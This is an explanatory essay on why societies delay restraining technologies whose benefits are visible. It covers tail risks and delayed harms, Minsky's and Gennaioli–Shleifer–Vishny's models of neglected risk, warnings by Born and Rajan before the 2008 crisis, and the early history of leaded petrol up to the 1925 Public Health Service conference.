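# Why societies rarely restrain a technology while its benefits are visibly accumulating

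## The question and four answers to it

Governments and companies have often let a technology spread for decades after the first sound warning about it. The usual examples are leaded petrol, asbestos, ozone-destroying refrigerants (CFCs) and the credit boom before the 2008 financial crisis. In each case, people could see the benefits while the warnings increased. The cause of these long delays matters in practice because a society that forgets old disasters needs a different remedy from one whose industries lobby well.

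The best-known collection of such cases is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), which covers the histories of fourteen hazards. The agency asked each contributor to date the first credible warning and the main actions or inactions that followed. *Twelve late lessons*, which draws the results together, reports that the gap between identifying a problem and acting effectively on it was usually years or decades, and in some cases more than a century. In a typical case, researchers had shown by 1897 that benzene, an industrial solvent, poisons bone marrow, but serious progress in limiting the damage began only in the 1960s and 1970s. In 1969 the Swann committee, a British expert panel, judged the evidence on antibiotics in animal feed strong enough to act on despite its gaps, but follow-up research on the committee's concerns about drug resistance did not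 come until the 1990s.

The agency chose hazards that were already well known, and most had ended in disaster, so its collection proves that long delays happen but gives little evidence of how common they are. Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, is more optimistic in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. He credits the industrial democracies with remarkable success against environmental and safety risks over the past several decades, even though regulation usually trails the technology. "We put millions of dirty cars on the road first", he writes, and then start cleaning them up. But he counts catching up later as success only if there is no sudden collapse or irreversible damage in the meantime.

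### Restraint, visible benefit and the burden of proof

Restraint is a binding delay, cap, condition, phase-out or ban on a technology or practice, whether the law imposes it or the makers do. The 1970s moratorium on the first gene-splicing experiments counts as restraint, but a company's promise to be careful does not.

A visible benefit is a gain that people can see now and credit to the technology, such as profit, jobs, convenience or growth. Prevention rarely produces one, because nobody can point to a specific case of cancer that a dust limit averted.

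The burden of proof determines whether makers must show safety or critics must show harm. The required level of proof is a separate matter, and a legal system can set it differently for each side. Sweden's 1973 chemicals law let regulators act on a scientific suspicion of risk but required manufacturers to show safety beyond reasonable doubt. The European Environment Agency's *Conclusions* says that changing the level of proof can radically shift the size of the costs of being wrong and who bears them. Andersen and Clubb observe in *Understanding and accounting for the costs of inaction* that political systems often place the burden so that policymakers respond to a warning only after someone has estimated the cost of inaction. That estimate is the hardest thing to supply for a hazard that has not yet done measurable damage.

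### Tail risks

A tail risk is a very large loss with a low probability in any one year. A financial crash is the standard example. Rajan (2005), then research director of the International Monetary Fund, illustrated the idea in *The Greenspan Era*, a speech to central bankers before the 2008 crisis. He described a fund manager who guarantees other people's debts. The manager collects premiums year after year, his portfolio looks steady, and he seems to beat his rivals without taking more risk than they do. Then a borrower defaults, and the investors discover their true exposure too late. Rajan warned that "the absence of volatility does not imply the absence of risk".

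A technology can do more harm than good on average and still produce only gains for decades. Suppose it yields 1 unit of benefit every year and carries a 1% annual chance of a loss of 150 units. The average loss is 0.01 × 150 = 1.5 units a year, so society is half a unit worse off, on average, for every year it keeps the technology. But if the years are independent, the chance of getting through twenty of them without a loss is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so most observers would look back on two decades of nothing but gains. The chance that the loss has happened at least once does not reach one half until year 69.

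An observer also learns little from years without a loss. If the yearly chance of the loss were 0.5% instead of 1%, the technology would be worth having, with an average gain of a quarter of a unit a year, and the chance of twenty years without a loss would be about 90%. Twenty such years are nearly as likely at the 1% rate, so someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should still put the chance of the 1% rate at about 47% after seeing them.

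In such a case the burden of proof nearly decides the outcome, because whichever side has to prove its case from experience alone will fail. Critics have no accident to point to. Makers would have to show that the yearly risk is no higher than 1 in 150, the level at which the technology breaks even, and doing so at the 95% confidence level customary in science would take roughly 450 years without a loss.

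Real regulators usually have more evidence than a count of bad years. Parson notes that airlines and nuclear plants suffer many small failures, from which their operators learn something about the large ones. Real tail risks also don't have a fixed probability of 1%. In *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, the paper that grew out of his speech, Rajan (2005) argued that financial firms can collectively make a rare loss more likely, as when fund managers crowd into the same investments to avoid falling behind one another.

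### Delayed harms

Delayed harm is damage that is likely or certain but appears years after exposure. Lead and asbestos are examples, although lists of ignored warnings tend to group them with financial crashes, as if the harm had been unlikely in every case. No individual asbestos worker was sure to fall ill, but across a whole workforce, deaths were close to certain. In 2001 the European Environment Agency expected many thousands of Europeans to die over the following fifty years of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by inhaling asbestos dust. Some of those deaths would result from past exposure and could no longer be prevented.

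The example fits this case if the technology still yields 1 unit a year, but each year of use causes 1.5 units of damage with certainty, thirty years later. The average balance is still a loss of half a unit per year of use. For the first thirty years every observer sees only gains, whereas with the tail risk about a quarter of observers would have seen a loss by then. If a government bans the technology on the day the first damage appears, 45 units of damage from the past thirty years of use are still to come, against 30 units of benefit already enjoyed.

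The two kinds of danger require different evidence to detect. Watching many cases at once helps with a tail risk, since a hundred unconnected plants that each run a 1% yearly risk of an accident will have about one accident a year among them. A delayed harm is no easier to detect in a hundred new plants than in one. Time, a close study of the people exposed first, or an understanding of how the substance acts on the body can help.

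While the delay lasts, a near-certain harm can look remote. Some asbestos workers took comfort from the healthy pensioners at the firm's Christmas party, overlooking the people the dust had already killed. The European Environment Agency calls this mistake the "pensioners' party fallacy". British officials made a related error over BSE, a cattle disease that later proved able to infect people. They cited the absence of evidence of harm when nobody was looking for any. Scientists identified the disease in 1986, but research into whether cows passed it to their calves, which eventually showed that they did, began only in 1989.

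Scholars of risk have made much the same distinction. Klinke and Renn (2006), in *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*, present a scheme from a German government advisory council that names classes of risk after figures in Greek myth. "Damocles" risks combine a low probability with enormous damage, as with nuclear plants, large chemical works and dams. "Cassandra" risks, such as climate change and the loss of species, have a high and fairly well-known probability, but the damage comes so long after its cause that people ignore or play down the threat. The scheme leaves out severe damage that is almost certain, on the ground that it is clearly unacceptable. Asbestos fits awkwardly with that exclusion, because societies accepted its toll for most of a century even though, in hindsight, that toll was nearly certain.

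Hindsight also matters to the definition, because a harm can be certain for decades before anyone has grounds to call it likely. Before 1974, no one had proposed that CFCs might destroy ozone, so no one was misjudging the probability that they would. The European Environment Agency reserves the word "ignorance" for this condition, in which people don't even know what kind of damage to look for, and says it ended for mesothelioma in 1959.

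### Why benefits count for more than harms

With both tail risks and delayed harms, the gains come first and are easier to trace. The European Environment Agency described this imbalance as it appears to a government deciding whether to step in. The costs of prevention are usually tangible, often short-term, and fall on someone identifiable, while the costs of doing nothing are vaguer, more widely spread and usually later. Parson starts from the technology itself. Its benefits tend to be anticipated, concrete, immediate and "privately allocable", meaning that particular people and firms can collect them, while its harms tend to be unanticipated, diffuse, delayed and collective. The two accounts fit together because much of the cost of restraint is the visible benefit that somebody has to give up.

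The imbalance also affects prices. Asbestos, CFCs and PCBs (a family of long-lived industrial chemicals) sold at prices that left out their damage to health and the environment, so buyers comparing products saw the benefit of a lower price but not the harm. According to the European Environment Agency, this unearned advantage helped keep technically better substitutes off the market for longer than was good for society.

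Scattered harm also tends to lack identifiable victims. Parson cites estimates that pollution from American coal-fired power stations caused 23,600 deaths in 2004 and, after tighter controls, 13,200 in 2010. According to the United Nations figures he uses, the 1986 Chernobyl reactor disaster killed about 35 people soon afterwards and will cause about 4,000 more deaths from cancer. On these estimates, pollution from American coal power killed more people in either year than Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident in history, ever will.

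The same comparison is a reason to treat the imbalance as only a tendency. Parson counts nuclear power and civil aviation among the well-managed risks. Their dangers are confined to a limited number of facilities or to highly standardised designs, competent organisations run them, and people dread the possible outcome so much that there is no significant political opposition to strict control in general. People may thus get more protection from a catastrophe they can easily picture than from a larger harm they cannot. He concedes that a few decades of low death tolls may be too short a record to show whether the risk of rare catastrophes is well managed, which is the same problem as with the 1%-a-year technology.

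### Four explanations

An imbalance of this kind makes delay likely, but it leaves open who or what causes the delay. One explanation is that during long good spells, people stop taking into account losses they have not seen recently. A second is that organised interests that profit from a technology defend it and shape the evidence about it. A third, known as the Collingridge dilemma, is that the harm becomes clear only when the technology is already too entrenched to control easily. The fourth is that restraint is expensive, so societies seldom impose it until substitutes have made it cheap.

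All four answers can be partly true, even of a single case. Ignorance may protect a product in its early decades and its manufacturers may protect it afterwards, until a cheap replacement determines when it is finally abandoned. The causes can also reinforce one another, as when a firm with sales to defend pays for research that keeps a question open. *In conclusion*, from the European Environment Agency's 2013 sequel, lists several barriers to timely action, including short political and financial horizons, the vested interests of powerful parties, the novelty of the scientific problems, and institutions that favour the status quo.

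Opinions differ on how much weight each answer deserves. Le Menestrel and Rode, in *Why did business not react with precaution to early warnings?*, attribute much of companies' disregard for warnings to economic motives. Likewise, according to the agency's 2001 preface, a lack of political will seemed to matter even more in the agency's histories than a lack of trusted information. Parson gives knowledge a larger role. He argues that nearly all the most contentious environmental disputes of the past half century began when scientists identified a new way for a familiar activity to do harm, as with smog from car exhausts, and he expects new mechanisms of harm to predict delay better than new technologies do.

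We can partly test these answers by looking at when restraint comes. If lack of knowledge is the main obstacle, restraint should follow soon after the science is settled. If interests or costs are the main obstacle, the delay should continue after that, and should be longest where the industry is large or the substitutes are poor. Serious limits on benzene came more than sixty years after it was proved to be a poison, which suggests that lack of knowledge was not the only obstacle.

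## First explanation: good times dull attention to rare losses

According to the first explanation, long prosperity leads societies to leave known dangers out of their decisions. The best evidence comes from finance before crises. Crashes recur often enough that people could easily have known about them, and the prices that lenders and investors paid partly reflect what they believed.

This explanation claims that in good times people neglect some risks, meaning that they leave a possible loss out of their decisions altogether. Neglect goes further than optimism. Someone who judges a crash unlikely can still weigh that probability against the damage a crash would do, but someone who neglects the risk behaves the same way however large the potential damage becomes. If the explanation is right, neglect should be most common in a boom, a period in which use, investment and measured gains all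 rise quickly. The potential damage also grows fastest in those years.

### How good years change borrowing

The American economist Hyman Minsky thought that long stability makes an economy fragile. In *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (1992), he sorted borrowers by how they meet their debts. A hedge borrower can pay the interest and principal out of income. A speculative borrower can pay only the interest, and has to take out new loans as the old ones fall due. A Ponzi borrower cannot cover even the interest, and must sell assets or borrow more to pay it.

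Suppose three firms each owe 100 at 6% interest, with 10 of the principal due this year, so each must pay 16. A firm that earns 20 can pay all of it and is a hedge borrower. A firm that earns 8 is a speculative borrower, because it can pay the interest but must refinance 8 of the 10 due in principal. A firm that earns 5 is 1 short on the interest. If it borrows that 1 and refinances the principal due, it ends the year owing 101.

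Minsky argued that over a long run of good years an economy drifts from mostly hedge borrowing towards speculative and Ponzi borrowing. Bankers are sceptical at first of the profit forecasts that businesses bring them. But in his simplest model total profits equal total investment, so the money that firms borrow and invest this year supplies the profits that repay earlier loans. As long as everyone expects investment to continue, firms keep making their debt payments as promised. Bankers, whom he called "merchants of debt", also make money by inventing new kinds of loan.

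The drift matters when conditions tighten. If the authorities raise interest rates from 6% to 9% to curb inflation, the firm that earns 8 now owes 9 in interest as it refinances. It has become a Ponzi borrower even though its business hasn't changed. Firms that were already Ponzi borrowers lose their net worth. Those short of cash have to sell assets, and prices collapse when many sell at once. In Minsky's account, the economy can reach this point without an outside shock.

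Minsky's argument does not depend on anyone forgetting past crashes, although fading attention would produce the same pattern. He attributes much of the pattern to bankers' search for profit. He also noted that governments since the 1930s had made another Depression less likely by supporting the financial system, and that this might encourage excess during booms. A lender who counts on a rescue can take more risk even while remembering past crashes.

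### Short memories and the prestige of wealth

In *A Short History of Financial Euphoria*, Galbraith (1990) gave a mainly psychological explanation. He thought that financial memory is extremely brief, so when the conditions that led to a disaster return, sometimes only a few years later, a new and often young generation greets them as a brilliant discovery. He regarded almost every financial innovation as a small variation on borrowing against too few assets. Holding companies in the 1920s issued bonds to buy shares, for example, and corporate raiders in the 1980s issued them to buy whole companies.

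He added a second cause, which is that people mistake wealth for intelligence. Most people find money hard to get, so they credit those who have a lot of it with special insight, and the rich are inclined to agree. Bank chiefs are also rarely contradicted, because subordinates defer to them and borrowers need their goodwill. During a boom, this prestige goes to the people who have grown rich from rising prices, and they tend to be the ones who believed in the boom most.

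Doubters lose standing at the same time. Early in 1929 Paul Warburg, a founder of the Federal Reserve System and the most respected banker of his day, warned that unrestrained speculation would end in a crash and a depression. Critics called him obsolete and accused him of "sandbagging American prosperity". That September the economist Roger Babson forecast a crash, factory closures and a serious depression. The financial weekly *Barron's* reminded readers that his earlier statements had been inaccurate, and a large brokerage told its customers that it would not be panicked into selling. Galbraith had a similar experience. In 1986 the *New York Times* asked him for an article on the stock market, then declined it as too alarming. The *Atlantic* published it in early 1987, to a sparse and unfriendly response, and the market crashed that October.

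Galbraith selected episodes that ended badly, so his book cannot show how often confident markets turn out to be right. If Babson really had a poor record, investors also had a sensible reason to discount him. Even in Galbraith's account, forgetting is only part of the explanation. He also wrote of a "vested interest in error", meaning that people who are getting rich want to believe they have earned it and resist any argument to the contrary. This interest distorts what people themselves believe, which is different from an industry misleading others about a danger it recognises.

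### Models of neglected risk

Galbraith's account fits almost any boom once it is over. *Neglected Risks* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) offers a more exact version that predicts when investors will stop thinking about a loss and when they will start again. It builds on representativeness, an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People overestimate the likelihood of whatever the evidence has made more likely than before, or more likely than elsewhere. Bocconi University's *If You Think Irishmen Are Red Haired You Won't See the Next* has an everyday example in its title. Red hair is more common in Ireland than in most places, so people picture the Irish as red-haired, although most are not.

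In the model, an asset will eventually pay either a high or a low amount, and investors receive good or bad news about which it will be. An investor who starts with a probability *p* of the low payment and then sees *g* good and *b* bad news items should revise that probability to (*p* + *b*) / (1 + *g* + *b*). The model's investors make this calculation but then multiply the odds of the outcome that the news has made less likely by a factor δ (delta) between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 they reason correctly, and at δ = 0 they forget that outcome.

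Suppose the asset pays 100 or 60, the low payment starts with a probability of 20%, and three good items arrive. The correct probability falls to 0.2 / 4, or 5%, but with δ at 0.1, investors put it at about 0.5%. Suppose they also refuse any debt that they think has more than a 1% chance of default. If they judged the probability correctly, the issuer could sell only debt that promises 60, which the asset can cover in either case. Because they underestimate it, the issuer can sell debt that promises 100, at a price of about 99.8, when its correct average value is 98. Investors now ignore a loss that started with a one-in-five chance of happening. The model can therefore explain why crises keep surprising people even though they are fairly common.

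The same habit produces the panic. Investors treat an occasional bad news item as an aberration, and change their minds only when bad news arrives more often than a correct reasoner would have expected, which here means more than one item in twenty. If one of the next ten items is bad, the correct probability of the low payment rises to 8.6%. But at δ = 0, investors who had forgotten the low payment now consider only that outcome, and the value of the debt falls from 100 to 60. Gennaioli and colleagues suggest that this may explain why investors stayed calm when the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in early 2008 but panicked when Lehman Brothers failed that September.

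In an earlier paper, *Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility*, Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2012) explain why booms also create more of the dangerous product. They assume that investors badly want safe assets and think only about the two most likely states of the economy. After a stable period, those are growth and a mild downturn, so investors ignore the possibility of a recession. Suppose a pool of loans pays 120 in growth, 90 in a downturn and 50 in a recession. A bank can issue safe bonds against the pool only up to the lowest payment it considers possible. A bank that considers a recession issues bonds promising 50, while one that considers nothing worse than a downturn issues bonds promising 90. In a recession, holders of the second bank's bonds would get 56% of what they expected.

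Even mild bad news can then do great damage. If it makes a recession seem more likely than a downturn, investors who wanted complete safety discover that they do not have it and try to sell. The banks may still think the bonds are worth buying but lack the money to buy back so many, so the price falls below the bonds' average value. This can happen even if nobody borrowed to buy the bonds, because the damage comes from how many were sold while people overlooked the risk.

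Gennaioli and colleagues found the pattern in several markets. In the 1980s, American banks sold mortgage securities designed to be almost unaffected by homeowners repaying early, as long as repayments stayed within their historical range. When the Federal Reserve cut interest rates sharply in the early 1990s, repayments rose far beyond that range and even the best-protected securities lost value. In the 2000s, investors bought trillions of dollars of highly rated securities made from mortgages and other loans. They knew that house prices could fall, but did not expect them to fall so fast or realise how much this would reduce the value of the supposedly safest securities.

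That last detail makes neglect more believable. Professional investors can know that a kind of loss exists and still never consider the version that would ruin them. However, the models assume this neglect, and their inventors chose historical episodes that fit. Research by Foote, Gerardi and Willen, cited by Gennaioli and colleagues, gives more direct support. It found that investors had not even contemplated house-price declines as large as those that occurred. Statistical studies of booms and crashes offer a broader test.

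The models also explain some hazards better than others. In them, neglect ends abruptly once enough bad news accumulates, which fits a hazard that gives no sign for years and then strikes. They explain asbestos less well, because bad news about it accumulated for decades and societies still did not restrain its use.

### What twenty quiet years should teach

It is reasonable to worry somewhat less during a good spell. Suppose a regulator thinks a new technology is equally likely to carry no risk of disaster or a 5% risk each year. Twenty years then pass without a disaster. That outcome was certain if there was no risk, and had a probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, if the risk was 5% a year. The regulator should now lower her probability that the technology is hazardous from 50% to 0.36 / (1 + 0.36), or about 26%. She has good reason to worry less about any given plant, loan or machine than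 she did at the start.

But if the technology has been a success, there are now many more of them. Suppose that exposure, the amount a disaster would destroy, has grown tenfold. The probability-weighted exposure was 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 units at the start and is now 0.26 × 10 = 2.6 units, about five times as much. If the regulator reasons correctly, she is therefore more confident that the technology is safe but also has a stronger reason to pay for protection. At ten times the original exposure, it would take 58 quiet years to bring the weighted figure below its starting value.

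People who distort the odds as the 2015 model describes reach the opposite conclusion, while those who have stopped thinking about the hazard never multiply its probability by the size of the loss.

| How the regulator reasons | Probability of the hazard after 20 quiet years | Weighted exposure (0.5 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct updating | 26% | 2.6 |
| Odds of the hazard cut to a tenth | 3.5% | 0.35 |
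| Hazard dropped from mind | 0% | 0 |

In the middle row, exposure has grown tenfold, yet the regulator believes less is at stake than before. In the bottom row, exposure could grow a thousandfold without changing the answer. The example assumes that growth doesn't change the yearly hazard. If makers learned to prevent accidents as they expanded, or spread the exposure so that no single disaster could destroy all of it, the case for more protection would be weaker.

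### Experiments on benefits and rare events

Psychologists have looked for similar effects in people with no investments to defend. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane and colleagues (2000) asked students about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. The students read a text that described either the benefits or the risks as high or low. Those who read that the benefits were high tended to rate the risks as lower, even though the text gave no information about risks. Those who read that the risks were low tended to rate the benefits as higher. In another experiment, the tendency to see beneficial things as safe was stronger when students had to answer quickly.

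The researchers concluded that people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology by their general feeling about it. If so, each visible benefit in a boom makes the technology seem a little safer, whether or not its safety has changed. But the evidence comes from students' ratings after reading a single short text, whereas a regulator has a staff and several months to reach a decision. The result is therefore more persuasive as an account of public mood than of expert judgment.

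In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron, Weber and colleagues (2004) asked a hundred students to choose between pairs of gambles. Half the students read a description of the odds. The other half had to learn the odds by pressing two buttons on a screen, as often as they liked, and watching the outcomes before choosing. One problem offered a certain loss of 3 or a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2. Of the students who read the odds, 36% chose the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned from experience.

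Small samples, rather than inattention, explain much of this gap. The typical student in the second group sampled only 15 outcomes, or seven or eight from each button, and at that rate between 43% and 48% of people would never see the large loss. But later draws also predicted students' choices better than earlier ones, which suggests that even those who had seen the loss gave it less weight as it became less recent. People in a quiet boom are in the position of the second group. Someone who warns them is trying to put them in the position of the first, but the students could trust the odds on the page, while people in a boom have to decide whether to believe the person warning them.

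### Brooksley Born and the derivatives market

Two warnings before the 2008 crisis show how this works among experts. In 1998 Brooksley Born chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a small American agency that regulated derivatives, contracts whose value depends on another price or rate. The market was growing fastest "over the counter", in private deals between firms rather than on an exchange. Born (1998) told Congress in *Concerning the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market* that three common types of contract had reached a face value of $28.7 trillion by mid-1997, 154% more than at the end of 1994. Their market value was around 3% of that, or $860 billion.

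The CFTC had exempted many of these deals from its rules in 1993. In May 1998 it published a consultation paper, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives*, asking whether the exemptions still made sense and, among other things, whether dealers should face new requirements on capital, record-keeping or sales practices. The paper proposed no rule, and Born insisted she had no result in mind.

Other regulators had tried to stop her from opening the consultation. Project On Government Oversight's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* draws on handwritten notes of a meeting that April. The note-taker is unknown and may not have recorded the exact words. According to the notes, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin said that the financial community was "petrified", and Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan worried that the business would move to London. On the day the consultation appeared,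 Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt (1998) expressed "grave concerns" in *Joint Statement* and questioned whether the CFTC had the authority to act. In July, in *The regulation of OTC derivatives*, Greenspan (1998) backed a standstill on new CFTC rules.

That September, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with large derivatives positions, nearly collapsed, and the Federal Reserve arranged a private rescue of $3.6 billion. Congress responded in October by barring Born's agency from acting for six months. A law passed in 2000 then exempted the market from almost all oversight. Project On Government Oversight, citing the official inquiry into the crisis, reports that the face value of these contracts rose from $95.2 trillion at the end of 2000 to $672.6 trillion in June 2008. The insurer AIG, which taxpayers had to rescue, had $79 billion of derivatives exposure to failing mortgage products.

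The officials had not forgotten the danger, although their reaction to the hedge fund's near-failure resembles the way investors in the 2015 model dismiss an isolated piece of bad news. On the day of the joint statement, in remarks that Born quoted to Congress, Greenspan said that the market had grown up in "unparalleled prosperity" and that losses had been remarkably small. He said a real test would eventually come, and that nobody would know how vulnerable the market was until then. A White House adviser repeated the point to colleagues. These officials could describe the tail risk accurately, but they gave more weight to the immediate prospect of legal uncertainty and lost business. That counts as underweighting a rare loss, but it gives little support to the stronger claim that they had stopped thinking about it.

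In her consultation, Born asked for information about a market that had outgrown its rules. She was not forecasting the 2008 crisis, and nobody can know what rules would have followed or how much of the crisis they would have prevented.

### Raghuram Rajan at Jackson Hole

By August 2005 the calm had lasted longer. Rajan gave his warning about hidden tail risk that month at the annual meeting of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, which that year celebrated Greenspan's long chairmanship. He presented data showing that American banks' earnings had become more volatile over twenty years, and that banks in several rich countries were no further from default than before, despite the new ways of passing on risk. He thought a "catastrophic meltdown" had become more likely, though still improbable. The financial system had survived the stock-market falls of 1987 and 2000–2001, but he doubted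 that these had tested it fully, because a credit shock might do more harm than a fall in share prices.

Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, pointed out in his reply, *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005), that output and inflation in industrial economies had varied much less over the previous twenty years. He thought modern finance had probably helped by spreading risk among more people. In 2001–2003 share prices had plunged and defaults had risen, yet lenders had kept lending. Option prices showed that traders expected calm markets.

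Some of this evidence was weaker than it looked. Twenty calm years would not be very surprising even if the chance of a crisis were 5% each year. Option prices add little, because traders who neglect a possible crash will also sell insurance against it too cheaply. Kohn's strongest point was that the system had coped with real losses in 2001–2003, which made it reasonable to become somewhat more confident. But this didn't resolve Rajan's doubt about whether those losses were the right test, and the crisis that followed began in credit.

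Kohn was aware of the danger, as Greenspan had been in 1998. He wrote that people naturally tend to project the recent past and might well believe the economy more stable than it was. Greenspan told the same meeting, in a passage that Econlib quotes, that long periods in which investors demanded little reward for risk had historically ended badly. These officials were familiar with complacency as a general danger, but were much less willing to believe that their own system might be an example of it. Mortgage investors similarly accepted that house prices could fall, but bought the securities anyway.

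### Whether insiders knew

Perhaps very little of this was inattention. Many people in finance may have seen the danger and carried on because they were paid to, and Rajan best explained how that could happen. In the 1950s and 1960s, bank managers earned largely fixed salaries and had little to gain from risk. A modern fund manager's pay rises steeply with good returns, which attract new money, and falls less with bad ones, because dissatisfied investors are slow to leave. Such a manager can fully understand the risk of a rare, large loss and take it anyway, because in a crash his rivals will lose money too and he can blame the market when he applies for his next job. Galbraith likewise described speculators who recognise a bubble and plan to sell before it bursts.

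Kohn had answered that most fund managers work for institutions that intend to stay in business, and that these would not let their staff endanger the firm for short-run gains. The crisis undermined that argument, but it is less clear that it supported the view that insiders knew of the danger. Gennaioli and colleagues stress that the firms that created the securities seemed as surprised as their customers, and that many were left holding large amounts of them. Firms that had sold insurance against early mortgage repayment also suffered heavy losses in the early 1990s. A company that knew its product was dangerous would have had good reason to get rid of it.

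But a company's losses do not reveal what its traders believed, because the traders may have collected several years of bonuses before the crash. How they invested their own savings would be better evidence. The two accounts also depend on each other to some extent. A seller who knows the danger has to find a buyer who does not, or one who is gambling with somebody else's money. Gennaioli and colleagues consider a version of their model in which the banks understand the risk and only the investors neglect it. In quiet years, managers who ignore the tail risk, whether by mistake or by design, also earn better returns and attract more money, so a cautious manager who is right about the danger may lose his clients before it arrives.

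The difference matters most for remedies. Rajan suggested that managers could be required to keep perhaps 10% of their pay invested in the assets they manage until a year after they leave. Kohn expected firms to evade pay rules easily. Even a rule that nobody evaded would work mainly on managers who recognise the danger. A manager who has stopped thinking about the possible loss would accept the condition without complaint, because he would think his own money was safe too.

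## Second explanation: those who profit defend the technology and shape the evidence

According to the second explanation, restraint comes late because the people who gain from a technology organise to defend it and can also influence what everyone else knows about its harms. Asbestos companies did this too, but leaded petrol is the clearer example because physicians had known since antiquity that lead was poisonous. Scientists warned General Motors about adding lead to petrol before the fuel went on sale in February 1923, yet American motorists could still buy it in 1995.

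### Why a few large gainers defeat many small losers

The economist Mancur Olson explained the basic logic in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When someone defends an interest that many people share, all of them benefit, including those who did nothing, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. A company with a large stake may still find it worth paying for the whole campaign itself, but a person with a tiny stake almost never will.

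In 1923 Thomas Midgley, who ran fuel research at General Motors, calculated that leaded petrol could capture 20% of the American market at a profit of 3 cents a gallon. That came to about $36 million a year, according to *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster* (Kovarik, 2005). Suppose leaded petrol did $1 of harm a year to each of roughly 110 million Americans. The total harm would be about three times the profit, but nobody would give up a day's wages to avoid losing a dollar, while the companies could spend millions defending the product and still make money.

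The experts who went to Washington in May 1925 to argue about leaded petrol faced this problem. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, told the meeting that he and his academic colleagues had come at their own expense and could hardly stay a second day. The government had no authority to pay even their train fares. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) lists fifteen participants from the three companies with the most to gain.

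As a product's sales rise, the gainers have more to protect and more money to protect it with, while the losers remain as scattered as before. By the late 1930s, at least 70% of American petrol contained the additive. If Olson's logic explains the delay, better evidence alone should do little to end it. The delay should end when someone with an equally large stake wants the product gone, or when a rich ally pays to organise the losers.

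### The warnings of 1922 and the deaths of 1924

General Motors wanted to overtake Ford by selling more powerful cars. Compressing the fuel and air more before ignition gives an engine more power and mileage, but ordinary petrol then burns too violently. Drivers hear this as a "knock", and it can damage the engine. In December 1921 Midgley's laboratory found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, to a gallon of petrol stopped the knock for about a penny. The company called the product "Ethyl" and left the word "lead" off the label.

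In October 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a professor of chemistry, warned the Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health". He expected lead dust to hang low over busy streets. According to Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?*, one official proposed an investigation, but the director of the division concerned objected that it might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether people were at risk. He preferred to rely on the industry for data. When the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked DuPont whether anyone had considered public health, Midgley replied that the question had received "very serious consideration". Nobody had done any experiments, but he was confident that the average street would be free of detectable lead.

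The companies realised that few people would trust a purely private study, so General Motors paid the United States Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. The first contract, in September 1923, left the bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 the bureau had to submit manuscripts for "comment and criticism". Two months later the newly formed Ethyl Corporation, owned by General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey, added "approval", which gave it a veto over government research. Bureau staff avoided the word "lead" even in their letters to one another. General Motors had insisted on secrecy until the work was finished, but in July its research director told the American Medical Association that the results would show no danger.

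That October, workers making tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's plant in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and turn violent. Within five days, five of the 49 workers were dead and 35 others seriously ill. A supervisor suggested that they had gone insane from working too hard. Midgley blamed careless workers, and poured a liquid over his hands in front of reporters to show it was harmless. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines published the findings of its animal tests, calling the danger to the public "seemingly remote". Critics at Harvard replied that the Bureau had tested too few animals for too short a time, in well-ventilated cages.

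New York City banned leaded petrol for more than three years. New York State prohibited only the concentrated additive and allowed the diluted fuel under conditions. These bans were real restraint and came quickly, but they followed visible deaths among factory workers. The slow poisoning that Clark had predicted would not be visible in the same way.

### One day in May 1925

Cumming called a conference for 20 May 1925. He had no power to forbid the product, and the Ethyl Corporation had suspended sales earlier that month. Charles Kettering, head of research at General Motors and president of the Ethyl Corporation, opened by explaining how engines work. Frank Howard later made the company's case. He said that ten years of research had produced an "apparent gift of God", which would make a gallon of petrol go perhaps 50% further at a time when the country feared running out of oil. He argued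 that only proof, not fear, should stop it, which in effect put the burden of proof on the critics. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour group, replied that it had been no gift of God to the 11 men it had killed.

Several critics wanted to reverse that burden. Haven Emerson, a professor of public health at Columbia, asked that no possibly dangerous chemical go on retail sale until someone had shown it to be harmless. Alice Hamilton, the leading American authority on industrial lead poisoning, said that a careful employer might control conditions inside a factory but nobody could control a whole country. She urged the chemists to find another additive. She pointed out that Britain had replaced a poisonous varnish solvent for fighter planes during a war, after 12 deaths.

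Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department offered the main evidence of safety. The fuel had been on sale for 27 months, and none of the Ohio cities that answered his enquiry had reported any illness from using it. He thought some poisonings should have appeared by then, especially among people unusually sensitive to lead. But lead is a cumulative poison, so one would expect no visible illness after 27 months whether or not the fuel was safe. Hayhurst conceded that perhaps nobody had yet been exposed for long enough. Henderson added that not one good doctor in a thousand would recognise a mild case. In Danbury, Connecticut, ordinary physicians had failed to recognise mercury poisoning in hatters whose hands shook too much to lift a glass of water.

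Few people knew that Hayhurst was also a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation. He had written an unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* endorsing the fuel's "complete safety", and had passed the Workers' Health Bureau's private criticisms to the government so that officials could prepare replies.

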